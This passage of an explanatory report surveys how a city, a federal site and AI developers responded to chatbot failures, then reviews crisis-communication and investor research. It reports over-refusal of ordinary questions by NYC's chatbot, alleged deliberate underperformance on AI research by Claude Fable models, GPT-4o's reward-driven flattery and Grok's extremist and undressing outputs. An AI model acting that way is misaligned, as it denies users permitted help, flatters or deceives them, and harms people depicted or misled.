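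In a statement to Engadget (2024), the city's technology office called the chatbot a "clearly marked pilot beta product", pointed to the warnings on the page and said the site had given thousands of people timely and accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams admitted on April 2 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, adding that only fearful people would run away from a tool because it was not yet working. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which she said had made bad mistakes early on and was now "almost perfected".

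The comparison fails because a driver with bad directions usually notices and turns around, while an employer who takes a share of workers' tips may never learn that the advice was wrong, and the workers lose that money. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Offenhartz that the mayor's approach was "reckless and irresponsible".

City officials knew of the danger before the reporters published their tests. At a panel in March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case himself while praising the chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, because a government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

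While Adams defended the chatbot, his staff patched it. They replaced a vague warning about "incorrect, harmful or biased" content with a more prominent one, but the chatbot contradicted the new warning when reporters asked it about professional advice. They also worked on the answers, and about a week after the first reports, Entrepreneur found that the chatbot answered some of The Markup's questions correctly. But it still said stores could go cashless, and it gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour when it was $16. The city may have been fixing the errors it had read about in the press, which would have left the untested ones in place.

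The city also had the chatbot refuse more questions. By January 2026, according to The Markup, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and they saw a notice to "ask an NYC government question only". Refusing questions prevents bad advice, but the chatbot refused too many. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) reports that it turned away questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying it knew only about city government, and that it failed to answer when asked who the mayor was.

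The auditors found that small changes in wording could determine whether a user got an answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" was sometimes enough, as was changing the word order of a question about summer camps. When they asked twice whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed reply. The auditors worried that people with learning disabilities or limited English would fare worst.

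The technology office and the auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The office claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors objected that it had left out some questions, and calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025 when they counted every question asked. The auditors' figures still relied on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate. They doubted the city's reports, which recorded no inconsistent responses that month although the auditors' own tests had produced some.

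The two sides also quoted very different figures for user satisfaction. In July and August 2025, people asked just over 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the replies with a thumb up or down. Fifty of the 70 ratings were negative, or 71%. The city divided the negative ratings by all replies, which gave about 2%. Both percentages are based on roughly the same few dozen ratings, and neither measures accuracy, because most users rated nothing and a user may be happy with a wrong answer.

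The chatbot was a small part of the audit. MyCity as a whole was supposed to be a single place to apply for all city services and benefits. The auditors found that after four years, more than 120 supplier agreements and over $100 million, it mostly sent people to existing websites. They recommended a review of whether to continue, change or end the project. They also recommended red teaming the chatbot, which means having testers deliberately try to make it fail. The technology office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. It said it already did red teaming and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

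By then the chatbot had been in "beta testing" for more than two years, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to end the test. The label, at first a warning that the product was unfinished, had become a standing excuse. Despite the label, the city had expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to the topics covered by 311, its general information service.

Adams left office at the end of 2025. In late January 2026, reporters pressed his successor, Zohran Mamdani, for examples of cuts he might make to deal with a $12 billion budget gap. He named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable" and said had cost about half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down, leaving a notice on its page that the beta test had ended.

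### America.gov and the answers that were right

New York was slow to act when its chatbot gave wrong answers, but a federal chatbot may have changed within hours because it gave correct ones. President Donald Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, as a single place to find government information. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led its development with the help of two families of language models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

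The chatbot based its answers on official sources, which often contradicted the president. It told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome, and that the Constitution barred Trump from being elected a third time. Democratic politicians shared the answers with delight.

In the Associated Press report *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) noticed that the chatbot's answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, which are matters of record. The next day, CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it no longer corrected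 Trump, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Raw Story's headline dropped the "appears", and Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report also stated as fact that the White House had made the chatbot stop.

The evidence does not support that much certainty. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the chatbot refused to answer some Axios journalists in the morning but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the afternoon, it was answering Lotz again. Reports also conflict on inflation. Dale said that on Wednesday the chatbot would no longer discuss whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. AFP, in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), reported that the chatbot flatly rejected a similar claim the same day.

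David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Axios some innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the line between what a model treats as factual and what it treats as political, so the answer could fall on either side by chance. That line may also differ between Gemini and Grok. The site also reuses some stored answers for up to two hours, so a refusal given to one user could be shown to others.

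These explanations fit Wednesday's mixed results better than Tuesday's switch, when several kinds of question about Trump began to draw the same refusal within hours. Stored answers could have spread a refusal but not created the first one. Someone may well have edited the system prompt or a filter and later loosened the change, but nobody outside the government has seen the instructions. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate information.

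If officials did intervene, they had an easier job than officials in New York. Telling a model to avoid elections takes one instruction, but the model has to read thousands of pages reliably to give correct advice on tips, rents and trash. That explains some of the difference in speed, but not the choice of which fault to fix, since refusing to answer a factual question from official records made the service less useful to anyone who wanted the answer.

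### Control, losses and embarrassment

All four organisations could have taken their chatbots off their own websites, so having that ability does not by itself explain why only some did. In Watsonville, though, the vendor could also shut the chatbot off, and it had other clients to consider. Microsoft, whose cloud service ran New York's chatbot, was in a somewhat similar position. It told Offenhartz that it was working with city employees to improve the answers. A supplier has less reason to overrule a large city whose mayor wants to keep the product than to switch off a chat window for a single car dealer.

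The losses fell on different people in each case. If a court had enforced the one-dollar sale, the dealership would have lost a vehicle worth tens of thousands of dollars. Moffatt bore the cost of Air Canada's mistake for 15 months, until the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. In New York the likely victims were workers, tenants and the business owners who unknowingly broke the law. This is external harm, which falls on others and which the organisation responsible does not pay for. The liability rules that can shift such losses back to a deployer vary by country, and the decision on Moffatt's small claim does not bind other courts.

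The strongest reaction in these cases came where the user was least at risk. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and lost money. New York invited business owners to rely on its chatbot for legal information, and they were still asking it about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025. Bakke was only playing, yet his joke brought the dealership's chatbot down within days. His prank was easy to see because screenshots of the chatbot's replies had spread across the internet. Bad advice to a shopkeeper is given in private, and neither The Markup's two later reports nor the comptroller's audit identifies a business that followed it. Such businesses may exist, but an owner who has illegally taken workers' tips has little reason to come forward.

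Withdrawal would have embarrassed some of these organisations far more than others. Leaving its chatbot up embarrassed the dealership, so taking it down was a relief. Trump had just called America.gov "damn good", so closing it on its first day would have been humiliating, and there is no sign that anyone considered it. Adams had presented the MyCity chatbot as proof that he was modernising the city. He had also said that fearful people take down faulty tools, which made it harder for him to change his mind later.

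The change of mayor in New York is the best test of this explanation, because the city and the chatbot stayed the same. Adams kept the chatbot for 21 months after the first reports, and Mamdani removed it within about five weeks of taking office. Withdrawing it embarrassed only Adams, whom Mamdani blamed for the budget gap at the same press conference.

The critical audit had also appeared two days before Mamdani took office, and after nearly two years it was no longer plausible that a few more repairs would be enough. Mamdani's official reason was money, but he conceded that the saving of half a million dollars, about 0.004% of a $12 billion gap, would not close it. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the press reports on the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. The 2024 reporting therefore helped to end the chatbot once it reached someone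 with no reason to defend it.

City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* calls the removal "an easy move" against something left over from the Adams years. The new administration kept many of the city's other AI tools and is expanding one that analyses street traffic, so it probably didn't remove the chatbot out of a general dislike of AI.

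## How have AI developers responded when their main models misbehaved?

When their main models misbehaved, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic usually removed one feature or one version, or changed the model while people went on using it. None of them shut its chatbot down. OpenAI could not do without ChatGPT, and the other three companies have also staked a great deal on their main models, whereas the dealership, the airline and the city did not need a chatbot.

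### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o between Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25, 2025. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed quickly. One asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. It answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

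OpenAI later wrote that it had watched how people used the GPT-4o update for two days, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said by Saturday that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and had promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). On Sunday he called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day.

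OpenAI's edit to the system prompt on Sunday night reduced the flattery while engineers prepared the rollback. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, suggested that OpenAI needed both because fine-tuning a model to flatter changes its weights, and an instruction alone cannot remove the behavior.

OpenAI explained the misbehaviour twice. In its first post, published within days, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called the post "relatively thin", but thought it more notable that the company had published anything. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

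OpenAI admitted much more in its second post, on May 2. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model slightly "off" and that it had released the update anyway, a decision it called wrong. Microsoft never gave a comparable account of Tay's "critical oversight". Still, OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and nobody outside the company could check it by examining the reward signals.

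The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to, because the restored version, from March, was still sycophantic, according to the Journal. People involved in training GPT-4o told the newspaper that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained the model on the ones they preferred. If so, earlier versions were already sycophantic and the April update made the problem worse. The same people said that colleagues credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users, so the model's main fault was hard to separate from its appeal.

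### The removal that users reversed

OpenAI made a more drastic change on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Whether this was a response to misbehaviour is debatable. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and companies routinely replace old models. But the Journal connected the decision to press reports of users who had developed delusions, and OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

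Protests began within hours. Some people complained that OpenAI had broken the way they worked, and others said they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reported that Altman was already making concessions by August 9. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates his announcement of a wider restoration of GPT-4o to August 12.

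From then on, all paying ChatGPT users had GPT-4o in their model menu by default. People on the free plan did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* quoted him conceding that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits. About a week later he admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

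The number of users who felt this way is unknown. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, 13% described dependence on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

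The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Most people who used the hashtag had taken a side. Lai's percentages therefore describe what the protesters said they had lost, but don't measure how common the loss was. The study also found that posts about having a choice taken away were more likely to mention users' rights. This suggests some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model, and a warning might have reduced that anger.

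Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in several languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Here too, people wrote about access but also argued over whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Both studies suggest that people who have adapted their work or habits to an old model can find a newer, more capable one a poor substitute.

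Users mourned Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, an older model family. Platformer, a technology newsletter, concluded that developers should give users several months to move to another model unless the old one threatens catastrophic harm. That rule was difficult to apply to GPT-4o because people accused it of harming individual users, some of whom had died.

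### How OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o

For the next six months OpenAI kept GPT-4o but restricted what it handled. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had patched the software around GPT-4o without changing the model's weights. The patch moved some of GPT-4o's riskiest conversations to a different model, but these were the conversations that people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant most wanted to have with it.

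During a livestream in late October, Altman remarked on how many questions he was getting about GPT-4o. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, and promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

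The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI calculated it as a share of all ChatGPT users, but the company had limited the model to those paying at least $20 a month and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat, which partly explains the low use. The Journal estimated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI's public announcement did not mention safety as a reason for scrapping GPT-4o. But in internal meetings, officials said they were scrapping it partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm, according to people the Journal described as briefed on the decision. In early February a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had forced OpenAI to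 act. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the company's explanation that its newer models had become good enough.

The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had gathered involved GPT-4o. But Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably feature in many such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

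Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and he called its removal "evil". The mother of a man who died alleges in her lawsuit that the same model coached him towards suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep the model. Nobody has counted the people it helped and the people it harmed in a comparable way, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI retired it too late or should have kept it. The six-month delay gave attached users time to adjust, but it also left a model that Altman had called harmful to some people available to anyone who paid.

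Even then OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o completely. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Software developers could still use it through the API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. On February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o, but it kept an older version from November 2024.

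### Google's missing people

Google switched off a smaller part of its product for longer than it had expected. In early February 2024 it gave Gemini, its main chatbot, the ability to create images. According to NBC Los Angeles, users soon found that when they asked for a German soldier in 1943, Gemini produced a racially diverse group in German uniform, and when they asked for a medieval British king, it produced a varied set of rulers that included a woman. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

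On February 22, about three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president of Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had turned off only images of people. Users could still chat with Gemini, and the search engine was unaffected. Several news reports, however, said Google had paused the whole image generator, and Fortune (2024) wrote that it had paused "the program altogether".

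Raghavan gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that pictures of football players, for example, would not always show people of one ethnicity. The tuning did not exclude requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan apologised but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

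Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was harsher in a staff memo reported by Michigan Public (2024), calling the offence and bias in Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" and promising structural changes. Google admitted fault more readily than New York's mayor or Fullpath did. It also had less to lose by switching off the generation of images of people, since hardly anyone could have come to depend on it in three weeks.

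On February 26, 2024, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", NBC Boston reported. The feature returned six months later, on August 28, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). At first Google offered it only to paying customers, in English. Free users began to regain it in February 2025, a year after the pause. Until then, 9to5Google noted, the free app had shown them a prompt to subscribe if they wanted pictures of people.

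Google relaunched the feature on Imagen 3, replacing Imagen 2, with new test questions and more red teaming. Gemini would no longer make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of children. Part of the delay may have come from waiting for the better model instead of repairing the old one. The two faults Raghavan described also called for opposite corrections, because engineers had to make the model more careful about history without making it refuse ordinary requests even more often. Google has not confirmed either explanation for the missed date.

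### Three failures of Grok

Musk's AI company, xAI, had trouble more often. Its chatbot, Grok, has a website and an app, but it also answers people from an account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone can read those answers, as with Tay.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. The replies stopped the same day. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, require a review before employees could change them and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Because the fault was in a written instruction, xAI could fix it by restoring the earlier text and had no technical reason to take Grok offline.

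Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Shortly before, xAI had added a line to its system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line and many of the posts, and temporarily stopped Grok's account from writing text replies. Grok's separate app stayed available, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following evening.

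Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please users. On July 12 xAI apologised and said that a faulty update to the software around the model had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The update had been active for 16 hours, although xAI had promised in May to monitor Grok constantly. xAI placed the fault outside the model itself, as Microsoft had partly done when it blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour. By then a Turkish court had ordered some of Grok's content blocked for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, and Poland's digital affairs minister had said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

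xAI was much slower over the third failure. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or almost undressed. Grok posted the results in public. On January 9, 2026, the company limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, while people could still make images without paying in the separate app. It was a weak remedy, since it reduced the number of people who could make such pictures without protecting anyone from those who paid. On January 14 X announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing through Grok's account.

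By then governments had begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of the wider restriction. The European Commission opened its own on January 26. Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access by early February after receiving assurances from the company.

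The order of events suggests that outside pressure mattered more in January than in May or July, although the company may already have been preparing the second restriction. In May and July Grok had said things that xAI had little reason to want, but in January it was carrying out users' requests with a feature that X had promoted, so a full repair meant giving users less of what they asked for.

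Grok stayed on the market despite all this. The developers of America.gov still used it in 2026, by which time its maker was called SpaceXAI.

### Anthropic's old model and its new one

In August 2026, Anthropic was accused of leaving a faulty model running. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, produced sexually explicit content in 10 out of 10 tests, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. A researcher reported the problem through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, but received only automated replies. Opus 4.6 was no longer the newest Claude model, but it still handled about 1.17 million requests through the API on one day in August. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services also offered it.

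Scott's newsletter is second-hand, openly opinionated and includes no response from Anthropic. It describes the company as having decided to keep the model live, but automated replies are poor evidence of a decision, since they are equally consistent with nobody having read the report. Ten tests show that the fault was easy to reproduce, but not how often ordinary customers ran into it. A deployer could also have added its own filter.

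Opus 4.6 stayed available. Dubach (2026), in a note updated on November 7, lists it as a legacy model that Anthropic will retire no earlier than February 5, 2027, a year after its release. Anthropic may have changed its filters without announcing it. If it did not, the company was relying on customers to move to newer models, which would reduce the harm gradually without a sudden removal. Scott warned companies that their products might be running on an old version whose faults the developer had already fixed in the newest one.

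Anthropic reacted within a day when its paying customers complained. On June 9, 2026, it publicly released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how well the model would help with AI research. Researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage", and the company backed away from the policy on June 10, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Though users saw this as misbehaviour, the model was working as Anthropic intended. The phrase "secret sabotage" suggests that much of the anger was about the secrecy.

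The complaint returned in November with a later model, Fable 5.2, and this time Anthropic defended itself. Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. He had built a tool that passed such work to other companies' models. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus answered the next day that the company did not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model replies to users. He added that the company had limited some research skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

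Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, says Anthropic admits that the model is too cautious but denies that it works against users. Anthropic and those users could be describing the same answers, because a researcher who receives bad code cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill, is being overly careful or is holding back. The fix depends on the cause. Anthropic could remove a limit on the server in a day, as it may have done in June, but restoring a skill that it left out in training would take another round of training.

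### What the developers switched off

Between 2024 and 2026, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update and later a whole model, and xAI removed Grok's text replies on X and certain kinds of image editing. All three chatbots stayed available throughout, except where governments blocked them. Meta took Galactica down completely, but it was a research demonstration without many customers.

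This is what one would expect if developers weigh what they would lose by each removal, because they lose far less by removing a part than by closing the product. It also fits the simpler explanation that in most of these cases the fault was confined to one part. Closing all of ChatGPT because of one bad update would have been senseless when the previous version was ready to use. Separating the two explanations would require a serious fault that affected an entire main product and had no quick fix. GPT-4o after the April rollback comes closest, since it was ChatGPT's default model and was still sycophantic. OpenAI kept it as the default for more than three months, until it had a replacement. That favours the view that developers weigh their losses, although OpenAI may not yet have understood how serious the problem was.

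The speed of these removals was more closely related to whether the company had a substitute ready than to how serious the harm was. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version about four days after the new one's full release. xAI returned to an earlier prompt less than a day after changing it. Google had no substitute for its image feature, so users went without it for six months. xAI took about two weeks to place any restrictions on sexualised images of real people, which were arguably worse than any of these faults.

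Opus 4.6 fits the pattern worst, because Anthropic is not known to have removed or changed anything. Part of the reason may be that many people use older Claude models through other companies' software, which can break if a version is withdrawn without notice. OpenAI similarly left a version of GPT-4o in the API when it removed the model from ChatGPT. Publicity may also have mattered. Grok's posts and ChatGPT's flattery spread widely on social media, while the Opus 4.6 report drew little attention and the explicit text went only to the people who had requested it.

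The pattern may also look stronger than it is because the best-known failures are the ones that companies were pressed to deal with. A fault that both the developer and the press ignore is unlikely to be recorded, so there could be many more cases like Opus 4.6.

Developers have published little about what would make them take an entire model offline. Guidelight AI Standards, a group whose chief scientist is the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, graded five of them on their public plans for a model that acts against its own maker. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused some of its own work after an incident and described the steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Scott reports one lawyer's explanation for why developers publish so little: a company that breaks a specific promise can be accused of deceptive marketing.

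## How do customers and investors react to each response?

Customers and shareholders can punish a firm for a bad response as well as for the original failure. Most research on their reactions involves imaginary companies or recalls of physical products. The experiments tend to compare firms' statements after a failure rather than their decisions to withdraw or repair the product.

### Matching the response to the blame

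Timothy Coombs, who studies how organisations communicate in emergencies, developed situational crisis communication theory. Its main claim is that the more people hold a firm responsible for a crisis, the more its reputation suffers. The firm should therefore accept more responsibility when people already blame it.

Coombs sorts crises into three groups by how much people blame the organisation. They blame it least when it is a victim, for example of a natural disaster, a false rumour or product tampering. They blame it a little more for accidents, such as technical faults. They blame it most for crises it could have prevented, including those caused by human error or deliberate misconduct. Blame also grows if the organisation has had similar crises before or has a record of treating people badly. A good record protects it only a little, and Coombs (2013) wrote in slides about the theory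 that there is "no real halo".

Responses range from less to more accommodating. A firm can deny that there is a crisis or blame someone else, play down the damage or its own part in it, or apologise and compensate people. Coombs doesn't recommend an apology every time, because apologies and compensation are expensive and an unnecessarily generous response can convince people that the problem is worse than they thought.

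Coombs expects a firm to tell people how to stay safe, show sympathy and take corrective action before it thinks about its reputation. Withdrawing and patching a chatbot are both corrective action, so the theory does not help a firm choose between them. It is more useful for judging the statements firms make when they do either.

When Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort" for Tay's posts, it presented itself as a victim, like a food company whose jars someone has poisoned. The next day it apologized, which is at the opposite end of the range of responses. Coombs advises against mixing denial with other strategies because this weakens the whole response, but Microsoft could fairly say that the attack was real and that it had prepared badly for it.

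The "unauthorised change" that xAI blamed for Grok's remarks about South Africa is harder to classify. People will see xAI as a victim if they think an intruder made the change, but they will see a preventable error if they think an unsupervised employee did, because xAI decided who could edit Grok's instructions. By the time Grok praised Hitler two months later, xAI had a history of similar crises, so the theory predicts that any excuse would have worked less well.

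Google wrote that Gemini's image feature "got it wrong", and OpenAI said much the same about its decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update. Both companies accepted responsibility, as Coombs recommends for preventable crises.

### Mistakes by programs and by people

Coombs's groups imply that people are more forgiving of a technical fault than of an employee's mistake. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested a similar idea on more than 2,800 people, most of them recruited online. Participants read about a company's error, which was randomly attributed to either a program or a person. In most of the experiments, they then rated the brand on a seven-point scale.

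In one test, 403 people read about an investment firm. When an error had cost customers money, participants rated the firm higher if a program was at fault (4.55) than if a manager was (3.63). When there was no error, the program and manager versions scored about the same, so a general preference for programs doesn't explain the difference.

In another test, participants could donate some of their $1.50 payment through an electronics retailer whose charity advertisement had called Covid-19 the "Chinese virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In both versions the retailer had already apologised and corrected the wording, so who made the mistake still mattered after that.

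Srinivasan and Abi attribute part of the difference to participants' belief that a program is less able than a person to plan, control itself or tell right from wrong, which led them to blame it less. In an experiment about faulty cruise control in cars, this belief accounted for 0.13 points of a 0.42-point difference.

The program's advantage disappeared or reversed under five conditions:

| Condition | Setting | Program's error without the condition | Program's error with the condition | Person's error, for comparison |
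|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program has a human name, "Charles" | Investment firm | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Program learns from data | Twitter | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Customers interact with the program | Fashion retailer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Task requires subjective judgement | University admissions | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Firm promises more human supervision instead of more technology | Carmaker | 4.71 | 4.13 | 4.63 |

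People judged the brand about as harshly as they did for a human mistake when the system had a human name, used machine learning or interacted with people. They judged it more harshly when the task was subjective or the brand had promised human supervision.

A modern chatbot usually meets several of these conditions. It talks with customers, runs on a model that learned from data, and often has a name such as Grok or Claude, so its owner probably shouldn't expect much leniency. Srinivasan used Tay as an example of the risk of giving a program a name and a personality, according to McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*. But she and Abi tested each condition separately, on people who had read a short description of the program and never used it. The studies also predate ChatGPT, and people who now use a chatbot every day may judge its mistakes differently.

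The supervision result suggests that xAI, which had promised that staff would monitor Grok, might have reassured people more by promising better automatic checks. However, the only evidence is 368 people's opinions of a carmaker, and the more reassuring measure is not necessarily the one that makes a chatbot safer.

### Blaming users, with and without sympathy

In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (2025), Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues first showed 58 Americans a news report about a company whose chatbot had failed. The participants did not agree on who was responsible, so a firm has some room to influence whom people blame.

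In the main experiment, 586 people read a news story about a chatbot failure at a fictitious airline. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline's reply always blamed the customers, but half of the participants saw a version that also expressed sympathy for those customers.

When the airline blamed customers without expressing sympathy, its reputation scored 3.96 out of 7 if the news story had also blamed customers, and 3.46 if the story had blamed someone else. With sympathy, it scored about 4.3 in both cases. Sympathy therefore helped more when the airline's account contradicted the news story.

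Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming users with empathy can significantly reduce the damage to a firm's reputation, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a sympathetic denial works better than a cold one. No participant saw an apology, so an apology might have worked even better. Fullpath's reply to the one-dollar car incident was close to the cold version, though most readers probably felt little sympathy for the pranksters anyway.

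All these participants judged a company from the outside, without losing a product they relied on. The users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had lost one, and the withdrawal itself angered them. An experiment about an imaginary airline cannot measure that reaction or show whether people who think less of a brand stop using it.

### How to measure investors' reactions

Share prices record what investors did with their money, but a share can fall for many reasons on the same day. An event study tries to isolate the effect of one piece of news. First, the researcher uses an earlier period, often several months, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers: α, the share's average return when the market is flat, and β, how strongly it follows the market. The researcher then calculates:

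abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If the share falls by 5% instead, the abnormal return is −3.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. Averaging over many events helps cancel out unrelated news about individual firms.

Investors' reactions are especially hard to measure for AI companies because news about one can move the share prices of others, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains. A study will underestimate the damage from a chatbot failure if the failure also lowers the index used for comparison, and overestimate it if rivals gain and raise the index.

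### Recalls of physical products

The best-known comparison of responses is *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009), which covers consumer products recalled in the United States between 1996 and 2007. Shares of firms that acted proactively when complaints came in lost more value than shares of more passive firms. Chen, Ganesan and Liu suggest that investors took quick action as a sign that the company expected large losses.

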